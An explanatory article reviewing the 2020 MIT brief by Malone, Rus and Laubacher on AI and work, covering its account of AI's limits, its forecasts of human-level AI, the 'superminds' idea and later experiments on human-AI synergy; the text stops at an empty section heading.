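# "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work": the 2020 MIT research brief by Malone, Rus and Laubacher

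## The brief, its authors and the task force behind it

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2020) is a 39-page research brief by Thomas Malone, Daniela Rus and Robert Laubacher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wrote it for the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, a university-wide study of technology and jobs. They argued that the AI of 2020 could perform only specific, limited tasks, and that machines with the full range of human abilities were probably still many decades away. They therefore expected the most promising uses of AI for the foreseeable future to come from people and computers working together in groups that Malone calls "superminds". They also argued that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, as they believed all earlier labor-saving technologies had done, although people who lost their jobs would need help to find new ones.

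Malone, Rus and Laubacher themselves used the word "therefore". They based part of their case for partnership on human-level AI being far off, so being wrong about that would also weaken the case.

### The forecasts of the 2010s

Malone and his co-authors were responding to warnings, made in books and papers from 2011 onward and spread by journalists, that computers could take over large amounts of human work within decades. The best-known estimate came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

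They started from 702 occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what workers in each occupation do. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then chose nine O\*NET measures of abilities and working conditions that were hard for machines, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations to predict the label from these measures, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and employed 47 percent of workers, while those below 0.3 employed 33 percent.

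Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the marked occupations and tested it on the other half. It reproduced the marks with a score of about 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This high score means only that the researchers had marked the occupations consistently. They acknowledged that nobody can check whether the marks were correct until computers actually take an occupation over.

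Frey and Osborne acknowledged that their 47 percent figure had a narrow scope. They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. They left out future wages, regulation and public resistance, and they looked only at the jobs of 2010, which excluded any new work that technology might create.

These cautions did not reach many people. In *The Work of the Future*, Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020) mentioned "a widely cited study" according to which robots or AI could soon perform nearly half of all jobs in industrialized countries. They presumably meant Frey and Osborne's study, but its figure was for the United States alone. They also described a *New Yorker* cover from late 2017, on which robots stride to work past a human beggar. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that between 65 and 90 percent of respondents in advanced economies thought machines would probably or definitely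 take over many human jobs, and fewer than a third expected better-paying jobs to replace them.

### The Task Force

MIT News announced the Task Force, which was planned to last two years, on February 27, 2018, and L. Rafael Reif, then MIT's president, commissioned it that spring. Its co-chairs were David Autor, a labor economist, and David Mindell, an engineer and historian who has written several books on how people work with machines. Elisabeth Reynolds, the executive director, also ran MIT's Industrial Performance Center, which studies firms and industries. The Task Force had 18 other professors, drawn from all of MIT's schools, and more than 20 graduate students, according to MIT News' *Report outlines route toward better jobs, wider prosperity*. A 22-person board of business leaders, former officials and academics advised it, as did a research board of 14 scholars.

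The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future also received outside money and support. Its *Work of the Future Leadership* page lists seven supporters, including the Ford Foundation, JPMorgan Chase and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Several examples in the brief are Google products, but nothing suggests that the company shaped the conclusions.

In an interim report, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2019) complained of "alarmist rhetoric" about robots and the end of work. But its members did not dismiss the public's fears, which they traced to the stagnation of the typical American worker's earnings since about 1980, even as productivity kept rising. They worried about the quality of future jobs but expected no shortage of them over the next two decades, mainly because more retirees, slower growth of the labor force and tighter immigration rules would leave rich countries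 with more openings than people to fill them.

Autor, Mindell and Reynolds kept to that position in the final report, released on November 17, 2020. They concluded that technology was replacing some work and creating other work, that its largest effects were arriving gradually, and that weak labor institutions explained why American workers had gained so little. Earlier machines had mostly displaced repetitive work, and they considered whether AI would displace work that takes judgment and expertise, such as that of insurance adjusters, paralegals and accountants. There they referred readers to the brief for a review of AI. They also quoted a passage from it on narrow AI and borrowed Rus's term "specialized AI". They presumably worked from a draft, because the publication list of the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future dates the brief December 17, a month after the final report.

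The brief was number 17 in a series. Other teams wrote about industrial robots, 3D printing, health care, adult training and unemployment insurance, so Malone, Rus and Laubacher limited their policy chapter to the issues they thought most closely linked to AI and left general questions of labor policy to their colleagues.

### The authors and what they wrote

Malone is a professor of management and the director of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, where researchers study how groups of people, or of people and computers, solve problems together. The brief takes its central term from his 2018 book *Superminds*. He had also worked on experiments testing whether groups have a general intelligence like the one psychologists measure in individuals, and the brief draws on them when discussing the value of social skills. Laubacher was the center's associate director and had long collaborated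 with Malone. In 1998 the two wrote about an economy of freelancers who find work through the internet, and in 2003 about "guilds" that could give such workers the insurance and training that employers used to provide. The brief's advice includes both ideas.

Rus directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and was the only one of the three on the Task Force. The brief cites her research on shrinking neural networks, small networks that keep a car in its lane, and a system that learns the rules of the road by observing drivers. None of the three held a post in economics. They relied on other people's work on the labor market, including that of Autor and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, and projections by the consulting firm McKinsey.

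The brief is a synthesis, with no new data, no experiment and no labor-market model that could produce a forecast. It cites journal articles and standard textbooks, but also newspaper stories, a company's press release, promotional videos and, for a first definition of AI, Wikipedia. Many of the business cases come from lectures in two online courses that MIT's management school and Rus's laboratory ran for executives. Such cases are good evidence that a use of AI is possible, but not of how common it is or how often firms try it and fail, because speakers tend to present projects that worked.

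On the larger questions, Malone, Rus and Laubacher gave their own judgments, which they usually introduced with "we believe" and to which they attached no probabilities. Readers can trace these judgments to evidence where the published research was extensive, as on past changes in employment, but there was much less evidence on the future of AI.

Axios covered the brief favorably in *Workers need help to maximize new machine colleagues*, published on December 19, 2020. It described the brief as "more evidence" that AI can augment workers as well as replace them, although the brief only collected existing evidence. Rus told Axios that she worried about the learning children were losing while the pandemic kept schools closed. Malone replied that the lost time with friends might matter just as much, because social skills would be more valuable in an economy with AI.

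In January 2021, MIT News interviewed Rus and Malone for its *3 Questions* series. Each answered from their own expertise, with Rus explaining the limits of AI and Malone explaining how it could complement people. Malone also put the jobs forecast a little more cautiously than the brief had, saying that AI would "eventually" create more jobs than it eliminated, which leaves room for a difficult period before then.

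### Specialized AI, machine learning and tasks

The brief's argument depends on a few distinctions, the first between specialized and general intelligence. A specialized system, also called narrow AI, can handle only a limited set of problems. Malone and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the top-ranked human Go player in 2017 but could not apply that skill to anything else. Watson, an IBM program, beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but the Watson that IBM later offered to help doctors make decisions was a substantially different version. People have general intelligence, so the same person can play a board game, calm a patient and find the way home when a road is closed. A machine with that breadth would have artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI.

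GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, did not fit this division well. It could perform a wide range of tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it. The authors called it a step toward general intelligence but warned against predictions that general intelligence would soon follow.

A second distinction concerns how a program gets its abilities. In classical AI, which dominated from the 1950s to the 1980s, programmers wrote knowledge as explicit statements and had the machine reason from them. Given "birds lay eggs" and "chickens are birds", it could conclude that chickens lay eggs. The method works only as far as people can state what they know, so it fails at tasks such as recognizing a cat in a photograph, which almost everyone can do but nobody can fully explain.

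Machine learning gets around this by fitting a program to data. The programmer picks a flexible mathematical function, f(x; w), where x is the input, such as the pixels of a picture, and w is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure then changes w little by little until the function gives the right answer for most of the examples, "cat" for the cats and "dog" for the dogs. If the fit is good, the function will also be right about new pictures. Malone, Rus and Laubacher describe a large bank that used the method on a sample of its credit card customers to predict which of them would fall behind on payments. The system found that an interruption in the direct deposits to a customer's checking account was a far better predictor than the credit scores banks traditionally use.

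In that case the bank's records showed who had fallen behind. Learning from examples with known answers is called supervised learning, and people often have to supply the answers by hand. In unsupervised learning the system looks for groupings in raw data, for instance by sorting unlabeled pictures into animals and cars. In reinforcement learning it tries actions and gets a reward for good results, much as a player learns from the score of a game.

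Deep learning, the technique behind most of the successes of the 2010s, is machine learning with a particular kind of function: a neural network of many layers, in which each layer passes its results on to the next. The parameters are the strengths of the connections. The brief illustrates this with face recognition, where some layers respond to eyes, noses or mouths and a later layer responds when these appear in the arrangement of a face. (Engineers seldom assign a layer its feature in advance. Training usually settles what each one responds to.)

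The remaining distinction, between jobs and tasks, comes from labor economics. A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over individual tasks. Lawyers preparing for a trial used to have junior associates search thousands of documents for the relevant ones. Software can now estimate the probability that each document is relevant, and an attorney reads the uncertain ones. One task has largely gone, but the attorney's job remains, with a different mix of tasks. Frey and Osborne analyzed whole occupations, and they acknowledged that their estimates missed cases where a machine takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others.

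The number of tasks a machine can do does not determine how many people an employer will want. That also depends on how much more customers buy when a service becomes cheaper or better, and on whether the employer has other work worth paying for. The authors' favorite example is encouraging. When banks introduced cash machines, they kept employing about as many tellers as before, who spent less time counting money and more time selling the bank's services. Autor and colleagues described a less encouraging case in the final report, an insurance company where a couple of dozen auditors checked the bills of outside law firms. The company built a system to flag suspicious charges, which saved it millions of dollars a year and freed the auditors for harder work. It did not dismiss whole teams, but it slowed hiring in the departments concerned, which also means fewer jobs over time.

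## What the brief said AI could and could not do

Malone and colleagues wrote that the AI of 2020 was "nowhere close" to matching the breadth and depth of human perception, reasoning, communication and creativity. They named five limits of this AI, most of them in deep learning. It needed large sets of labeled data, could fail when its input changed slightly, used enormous amounts of computing, did not explain its answers and could not reason. They expected researchers to ease these limits gradually, and their forecast for human-level AI depends partly on how long that would take.

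### The five limits

Supervised learning may need correct answers for thousands or millions of examples. Labeling them by hand is slow and expensive, and if the labels are biased, the network reproduces the bias. Rus repeated the point in January 2021, in MIT News' *Thomas Malone and Daniela Rus on how AI will change work*. By then, language models could already be trained without hand labeling, because they learn by predicting the next word of a text, and the text itself contains the right answer. The brief listed this approach, under the name unsupervised learning, among the promising remedies. By 2026 it was the normal first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a first stage on raw text and a second stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems,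 write code and act as an assistant.

The brief illustrates brittleness with two almost identical photographs of a dog. A network classifies the first as a dog and the second as an ostrich. To make such a picture, an attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the score for "ostrich". If that score were a weighted sum of the pixels, Σ wᵢxᵢ, then moving every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, would raise the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Each pixel changes very little, but a photograph has so many of them that the total can be large. Real networks are more complicated, but for very small changes they behave much like a weighted sum.

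Random noise can cause errors too, and Malone, Rus and Laubacher concluded that many networks worked only "most of the time", which is not good enough for critical uses. Unusual conditions still caused trouble in 2026. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, for *Fortune*, that Waymo's robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones in May and kept doing so after the company made corrections.

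Computing cost comes from the amount of arithmetic. For each token (a word or piece of a word), each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition to produce the network's answer, and about four more operations to calculate how the parameter should change, for a total of about six. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Chuan Li gave almost the same number in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview for the cloud computing company Lambda.

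Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Six years at that rate would multiply it more than 15,000 times. But Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is at most about 320 times GPT-3's total. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get far more from each operation, but still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

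Neural networks are opaque because of how they store what they learn. A programmer can trace a decision made by traditional software to a particular rule, but a neural network's decision depends on millions or billions of numbers with no stated meaning. Malone, Rus and Laubacher worried that users could not learn from such systems or notice abnormal behavior before it did harm. They described several lines of research on this problem, such as highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. The problem was still serious enough in November 2026 for OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to propose limits on the power of new models. According to Kaplan, companies would promise not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor what AI does.

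The brief was most categorical about reasoning. Malone and colleagues wrote that machine learning systems recognized patterns but could not infer symbols, abstractions and functional connections as people easily do. A program that translated English into French had "no idea what is being said". They hoped for progress from combining neural networks with explicit logic, as in the system that learned the rules of the road.

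Of the limits the brief described, this one is now the least accurate. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. These problems require an original argument about abstract objects, which is hard to describe as mere pattern recognition. By November 2026 AI was also contributing to research. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it was already greatly speeding up AI development.

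### Two wrong figures

Malone, Rus and Laubacher wrote that "the electricity alone" for training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million, but they gave no source. The number probably comes from Li, who calculated that training would take 355 years on a single Nvidia V100 chip and multiplied that by a rental price of $1.50 an hour. But that price covers the chip and the data center as well as the power. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), the training used 1,287 megawatt-hours, so $4.6 million would mean a price of about $3.57 per kilowatt-hour. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost around $129,000.

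The brief also credits OpenAI with the finding that the power requirements of large models rose 300,000-fold "in 2018" and were doubling every 3½ months. These two numbers cannot both be right, because doubling every 3½ months gives only about elevenfold growth in a year. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covered the whole period since 2012 and measured computation rather than electrical power. At its doubling time of 3.4 months, 300,000-fold growth takes a little over five years. OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations in well-known training runs or estimated them from the chips and days used, as its *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* explains. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the electrical power needs of the leading AI supercomputers have grown much more slowly, doubling every 13 months. The brief was right that training was quickly getting expensive, but it greatly overstated the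 growth in electricity use.

### GPT-3 and the 19-neuron network

The brief discusses GPT-3 in several places but doesn't reach a clear overall judgment of it. The brief presents it as both a step toward general intelligence and an example of runaway cost. It also lists GPT-3 under ways to *reduce* the computing load, because GPT-3 is a Transformer, a type of network that trains more efficiently by processing all the words of a passage in parallel. But developers used that efficiency to build much larger models. The brief says GPT-3 was "fueling a revolution" in chatbots and mentions Lemonade, an insurance startup that used it to process routine claims automatically. It also says that GPT-3 didn't really "understand" anything it generated.

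Malone, Rus and Laubacher said little about how people used GPT-3, which was probably the most important new thing about it. Earlier language models needed further training for each task. With GPT-3, a user could describe the task and give a few examples in the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. One system could therefore translate, answer questions and write short news articles. People who tried to tell its articles from human ones were correct about 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

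Li also doubted that GPT-3 reasoned much, and suspected that the examples mainly helped it find relevant patterns in what it had stored. But Li concluded from its arithmetic that the model had to some degree learned to work with numbers. It got every two-digit addition right and just under 10 percent of five-digit ones. Memorizing a tenth of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums, at five tokens each, would take 5 billion tokens, or 1.7 percent of all the training text, and Li thought it implausible that the internet contained so many sums. So there was already some evidence in 2020 that predicting words could produce more than pattern matching, though it was easy to overlook because the model failed most of the harder sums.

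The brief gives a more hopeful account of small networks. It describes handwriting software that learned to recognize digits from 10 examples as accurately as from the usual 60,000, and pruning methods that removed 80 to 90 percent of a network's parameters without loss of accuracy. It also describes a "neural circuit policy", from research in which Rus took part. A differential equation governs each neuron in this kind of network, so the neuron's activity changes continuously over time in response to its inputs, whereas an ordinary artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Each neuron can therefore do more, and the network needs fewer of them. The researchers took inspiration from the nematode, a tiny worm that moves and navigates with a very small nervous system.

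A network of 19 such neurons kept a car in its lane and outperformed conventional networks with more than 100,000 nodes. The smaller network needed less computation and was less opaque, since an engineer might be able to follow what 19 neurons are doing. But lane-keeping is a narrow task, so this success is weak evidence that small networks could translate or write. The general systems of 2026 mostly came from using much larger models and more computation.

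### Where machine learning helps

Malone and colleagues offered managers a two-part test for whether machine learning would suit a task. There must be enough data, often hundreds, thousands or millions of examples, and the data must contain an actual pattern. Amazon meets both conditions when it predicts which kinds of customers will buy which products, because it has records of vast numbers of purchases and people with similar tastes buy similar things. But Malone and colleagues thought no amount of machine learning was likely to predict an individual shopper's exact path through a mall. The shopper may stop because of a window display or a phone call, which can't be predicted from records of other people's walks.

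The test is sensible but harder to apply than it looks, because often nobody knows whether there is a pattern until somebody has trained a system and tried it on new cases. General language models have also loosened the first condition, since a company with only three examples of a task can put them in a prompt and rely on what the model learned from other text. Malone, Rus and Laubacher recognized that prediction was difficult. They rejected statements such as "computers will never be really creative", and wrote that they knew of no such claim that they believed.

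They saw promise in three areas:

- **Sensing.** AI sometimes interpreted X-rays better than physicians did, and Airbus used sensor data and maintenance records to predict when aircraft would need attention.
- **Deciding.** Machines could usually match or beat people where the inputs and desired outcomes were precise and there were many past cases, as in credit decisions.
- **Creating.** Software wrote reports of Little League baseball games from the statistics, and designed parts such as heat exchangers. Contracts and sales proposals seemed likely to follow.

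Malone, Rus and Laubacher expected people to keep an advantage in four other kinds of work. The first is work that needs social skills, such as comforting a patient with cancer. The second is unpredictable physical work, such as repairing the plumbing under a kitchen sink. The third is work that needs common sense. For example, a receptionist knows that somebody calling from out of town probably doesn't want a table at a local restaurant in five minutes. The fourth is work that needs general intelligence to handle new situations, such as seeing flames from a forest fire across the freeway ahead while driving.

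Waymo provided something close to a test of that last example. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most human drivers would have understood what the police cars were doing without having practiced for it. Six days later, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company said there were no injuries or collisions.

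In ordinary driving, Waymo's record is much better than people's. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab told Sataua that the company's numbers were hard to interpret because its software keeps changing, and that remote staff still help the cars when they have trouble. The brief's example has still held up fairly well, because a machine can be safer than people on average and handle a rare situation badly. Companies may still use such a machine if they can keep it away from those situations or have a person on call.

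### "Many decades"

Malone and his co-authors based their forecast of human-level AI on a 2015 review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They summarized it as showing that, in the 60 years since the field began, experts and nonexperts had on average predicted that human-level AI was about 20 years away. They thought it "very unlikely" that the prediction would be right this time, and concluded that human-level AI was probably still many decades off.

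The first step is reasonable. If people have given the same answer for 60 years and been wrong each time they could be checked, another expert who says "20 years" should not persuade anyone. But that gives no reason to expect a distant date, because the forecasters' record would look the same in 2020 whether human-level AI was 20 years away or 80.

The long wait is itself weak evidence for a distant date. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event purely from how often it has failed to happen. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). The field dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so in 2020 *n* was 64. The rule gives 20/85, or about 24 percent, for the following 20 years, and reaches 50 percent only after 65 years. Even 24 percent is much higher than "very unlikely" suggests. The rule also treats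 every year alike, which is hard to defend when the computation in the largest training runs had just grown 300,000-fold. The brief's list of limits was a better argument, but it has weakened as researchers have overcome some of them.

Cotra considered a much earlier date than the brief did. Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra read a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, as showing that Anthropic had already passed that threshold. If the acceleration compounds because better AI speeds up work on its successor, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation cannot settle the date, because a lack of chips or of time to run experiments could slow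 progress. But if AI already speeds up the research that improves it, the brief's "very unlikely" looks much too confident for the 20 years after 2020.

### A map of where AI is used

Malone and Laubacher later returned to the question of which tasks AI can do, using data. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026), which both worked on, began with about 20,000 tasks from O\*NET, the occupational database that Frey and Osborne had used. Many of these tasks combine several activities, so the researchers had a language model split them up. For example, "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" became three activities. They arranged the results into hierarchies, using a dictionary database that links general verbs to more specific ones, and corrected the hierarchies by hand. The final version has 39,603 entries in three branches: acting on information, acting on physical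 objects, and interacting with other people or systems.

They then placed two sets of AI systems on the map: 13,275 applications listed on the website There's an AI for That, and 20.8 million robots counted by the International Federation of Robotics. A language model sorted the applications by main activity, and the researchers sorted the robots. Because a floor-cleaning robot and a software product are hard to compare as units, they weighted both sets by estimated market value.

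| Type of activity | Share of AI market value |
|---|---|
| Acting on information | 72% |
| Interacting | 48% |
| Acting on physical objects | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some activities, such as transferring information to somebody, belong to two branches. Creating information alone accounts for 36 percent, so the brief's high expectations for machines that create were justified. Just 1.6 percent of activities account for over 60 percent of the value. More than three quarters of the robots clean floors, and the mix of robot uses barely changed between 2015 and 2024. This fits the brief's view that unpredictable physical work would stay difficult for machines.

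But use is an imperfect guide to capability. A product on the market shows that somebody thought AI could help with an activity, but not how well it performs or whether it replaces workers or assists them. A gap on the map is even harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues point out that the technology may not be good enough, that it may work but be unprofitable, or that nobody may have thought of it yet. They fill some gaps by assuming that if AI can do a general activity, such as writing, it can probably do most specific kinds of it, but they have not yet tested this. The map also probably understates the range of the most capable systems, because it sorts each application by its main activity. A general chatbot may draft contracts, check code and plan a trip, but it counts as one application under one activity.

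## The claim that people and computers work best together

The second main claim by Malone and colleagues was that they expected groups of people and computers to do things that neither could do before. They based it on the idea that if machines do some tasks better and people do others better, it seems sensible to give each the work that suits them. Four years later, Malone helped check part of the claim against more than a hundred experiments, and the result surprised him.

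### Superminds

In his 2018 book *Superminds*, Malone defined a supermind as a group of individuals who act together in ways that seem intelligent. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *What are superminds?* gives companies, governments, labor markets and the editors of Wikipedia as examples. The definition covers nearly every organization, including those that use computers badly, so we learn little about how well a group works from calling it a supermind. The claim worth testing is that well-designed groups of people and computers will outperform either alone.

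The argument for this claim is that a job can be divided into parts, with each part done by whoever does it better. If hᵢ is how well a person does part i and aᵢ is how well an AI does it, the total is Σ max(hᵢ, aᵢ). This is never less than Σ hᵢ or Σ aᵢ, and it is greater than both whenever the person is better at one part and the AI at another. If the AI is better at every part, dividing the job gains nothing. To reach this total, somebody must also know who is better at each part, and passing work back and forth must not reduce performance.

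Malone and his co-authors thought many of the most important uses of AI would come in groups larger than one person and one machine, because the internet had made it possible to connect people and computers on a huge scale. They called this hyperconnectivity, and acknowledged that it had also helped to spread misinformation and extremist beliefs. In these larger groups, a computer might be a tool or an assistant, but also a peer, a manager, or a trader in the same market as people. They wanted designers to think about "computers in the group" instead of "humans in the loop", where a machine runs a process and a person checks it.

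They contrasted this with what the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", such as automated telephone menus and self-service checkouts. Malone and colleagues say these systems replace workers but raise productivity very little. Often the customer does part of the employee's work, and the service gets worse.

The brief's criticism of telephone menus is fair, but it compares bad automation with good partnership. A machine could also replace people and do the work much better than they did. The brief's only real answer to that possibility is its list of things people do better, such as comforting patients and handling new situations, so its case for partnership holds only as long as people remain better at those things.

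### A depression service that stayed on paper

The brief gives one example of its method for designing superminds, a system for detecting and treating depression among adults in Japan. The MIT center ran the project with the drug company Takeda from March 2019 to February 2020, as Laubacher, Giacomelli and colleagues (2020) describe in *Using a supermind to design a supermind*. Takeda had recently developed a new drug for depression, and its managers also wanted to find treatments beyond pills.

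Thirty-eight Takeda executives attended two-day workshops, first at MIT and then in Tokyo. For the second, Malone prepared seven "conceptual moves", which are ways of changing an existing process to get new ideas. One is to take a decision made by one person and consider how a hierarchy, a democracy, a market, a community or an ecosystem would make it. Another is to borrow from a distant field, as in "an Uber for dog walking". The executives produced six proposals, and 14 people connected with MIT commented on them. Giacomelli, the design lab's head of innovation, combined the best parts into one plan called CareNet.

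CareNet would have had two parts. Smile@ was for people who wanted to feel happier, and DEMI was for people with a diagnosis. The designers hoped that Smile@'s focus on happiness would avoid the stigma of depression and attract some people in its early stages. Both parts would draw on reports from users and those close to them, as well as social media posts, phone sensors and the weather. Mental health experts would make diagnoses and recommend treatments with the help of AI, and the algorithms would improve as data accumulated. The plan also included online counselors and volunteers for family caregivers.

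Nobody seems to have tested these ideas on patients. Laubacher and colleagues, who had all worked on the project, evaluated the business concept, the effect on Takeda and what the MIT team had learned. In a survey after the Tokyo workshop, 93 percent of respondents said they were somewhat or very likely to recommend the program to colleagues. By Takeda's count, the ideas had reached more than 200 employees. These figures show that the executives enjoyed the workshops, but they don't show whether CareNet would help anyone with depression.

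Takeda was considering giving the design away in the hope that another organization would build it. In February 2020, MIT News' *How to tackle depression in Japan?* described CareNet as a theoretical platform. MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Takeda Superminds Program*, a web page still online in April 2026, calls it a "theoretical technology". There is no sign of a pilot. The brief says only that its method helped a company *design* a system, but a reader could easily take the example as evidence that such systems work.

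A later project had a similar limitation. *Supermind Ideator* (2023) presents a generative AI tool for creative problem-solving. Forty people, most with at least 10 to 20 years of experience in their field, tried it while thinking aloud. They generally liked it, but that doesn't show that it helped them have better ideas.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguished two ways a combination can succeed. In *human augmentation*, a person with an AI does better than the person alone. In *human-AI synergy*, the pair does better than either alone. Most people who praise human-AI teams have synergy in mind, because without it one could use whichever of the two is better.

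They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and both together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, and those 74 contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. For each comparison they calculated Hedges' g, which is the combination's average score minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the combination did better.

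| Comparison | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … on creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … where people were stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

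So there was augmentation on average, but no synergy. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals were more likely to publish studies in which AI helped people. They found no signs of such a bias in the synergy results. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called the lack of synergy "our most surprising finding."

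The split between decision and creation tasks is less certain than it looks. In a decision task people choose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference in results between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the gain on creation tasks was not significantly different from zero and came from only 34 comparisons. The press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), claimed more strongly that on many creative tasks the collaborations were often better than the best of humans or AI alone.

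Relative strength mattered more. Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks the participants saw the AI's answer and then made the final choice. If the AI's accuracy is p, and people correct a share c of its mistakes but change a share b of its correct answers to wrong ones, their involvement changes the accuracy by (1 − p)c − pb. With the birds, people raised the accuracy by 17 percentage points. Since the AI was wrong only 27 percent of the time, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its mistakes. With the hotel reviews, they changed more answers from right to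 wrong than from wrong to right, and would have scored four percentage points higher by accepting everything the AI suggested.

Combining the participants' judgments with the AI's could still have improved accuracy. If their mistakes on the reviews were independent, both would have been wrong only 12 percent of the time (0.27 × 0.45), so someone who always knew which to trust could have been right 88 percent of the time. But the participants were poor at judging which to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, a hypothesis that fits both the example and the overall pattern.

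### How much of the claim did the experiments test?

A defender of the brief could reply that the study left out the cases most important to the claim. To measure synergy, the researchers needed separate scores for people alone and AI alone. They acknowledge that they therefore excluded tasks that people, AI or both could not do alone, which are the tasks the brief had promised. This is a serious gap in the evidence, but it does not support the claim. Supporting it would require showing a group of people and computers doing something that neither could do separately. CareNet might have been such a case, but it remained a plan.

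The experiments also hardly tested the brief's central idea, dividing the work between people and AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. This approach has done badly, and it is close to the "human in the loop" arrangement that Malone and colleagues wanted designers to move beyond. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a large gain or a considerable loss.

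Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the studies had conditions with this feedback.

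The estimated synergy was 0.12 where participants got feedback and −0.17 where they did not. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak: the data were a little more than twice as likely if feedback mattered as if it didn't. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers. Synergy in those studies was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback may let people learn which explanations to trust.

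Still, none of the 74 studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. In three studies with more detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about it. But following a better AI only brings the pair closer to the AI's own score. To beat that score, people have to do something harder and learn which particular answers to reject.

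People may not need to make the final decision. Berger and his co-authors point out that synergy is well documented when a person and an AI judge a case independently and a statistical rule combines their answers. This is closer to "computers in the group", since the person contributes a judgment but doesn't make the final decision. Professionals who are used to making that decision may not welcome the change.

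### An AI in place of a colleague

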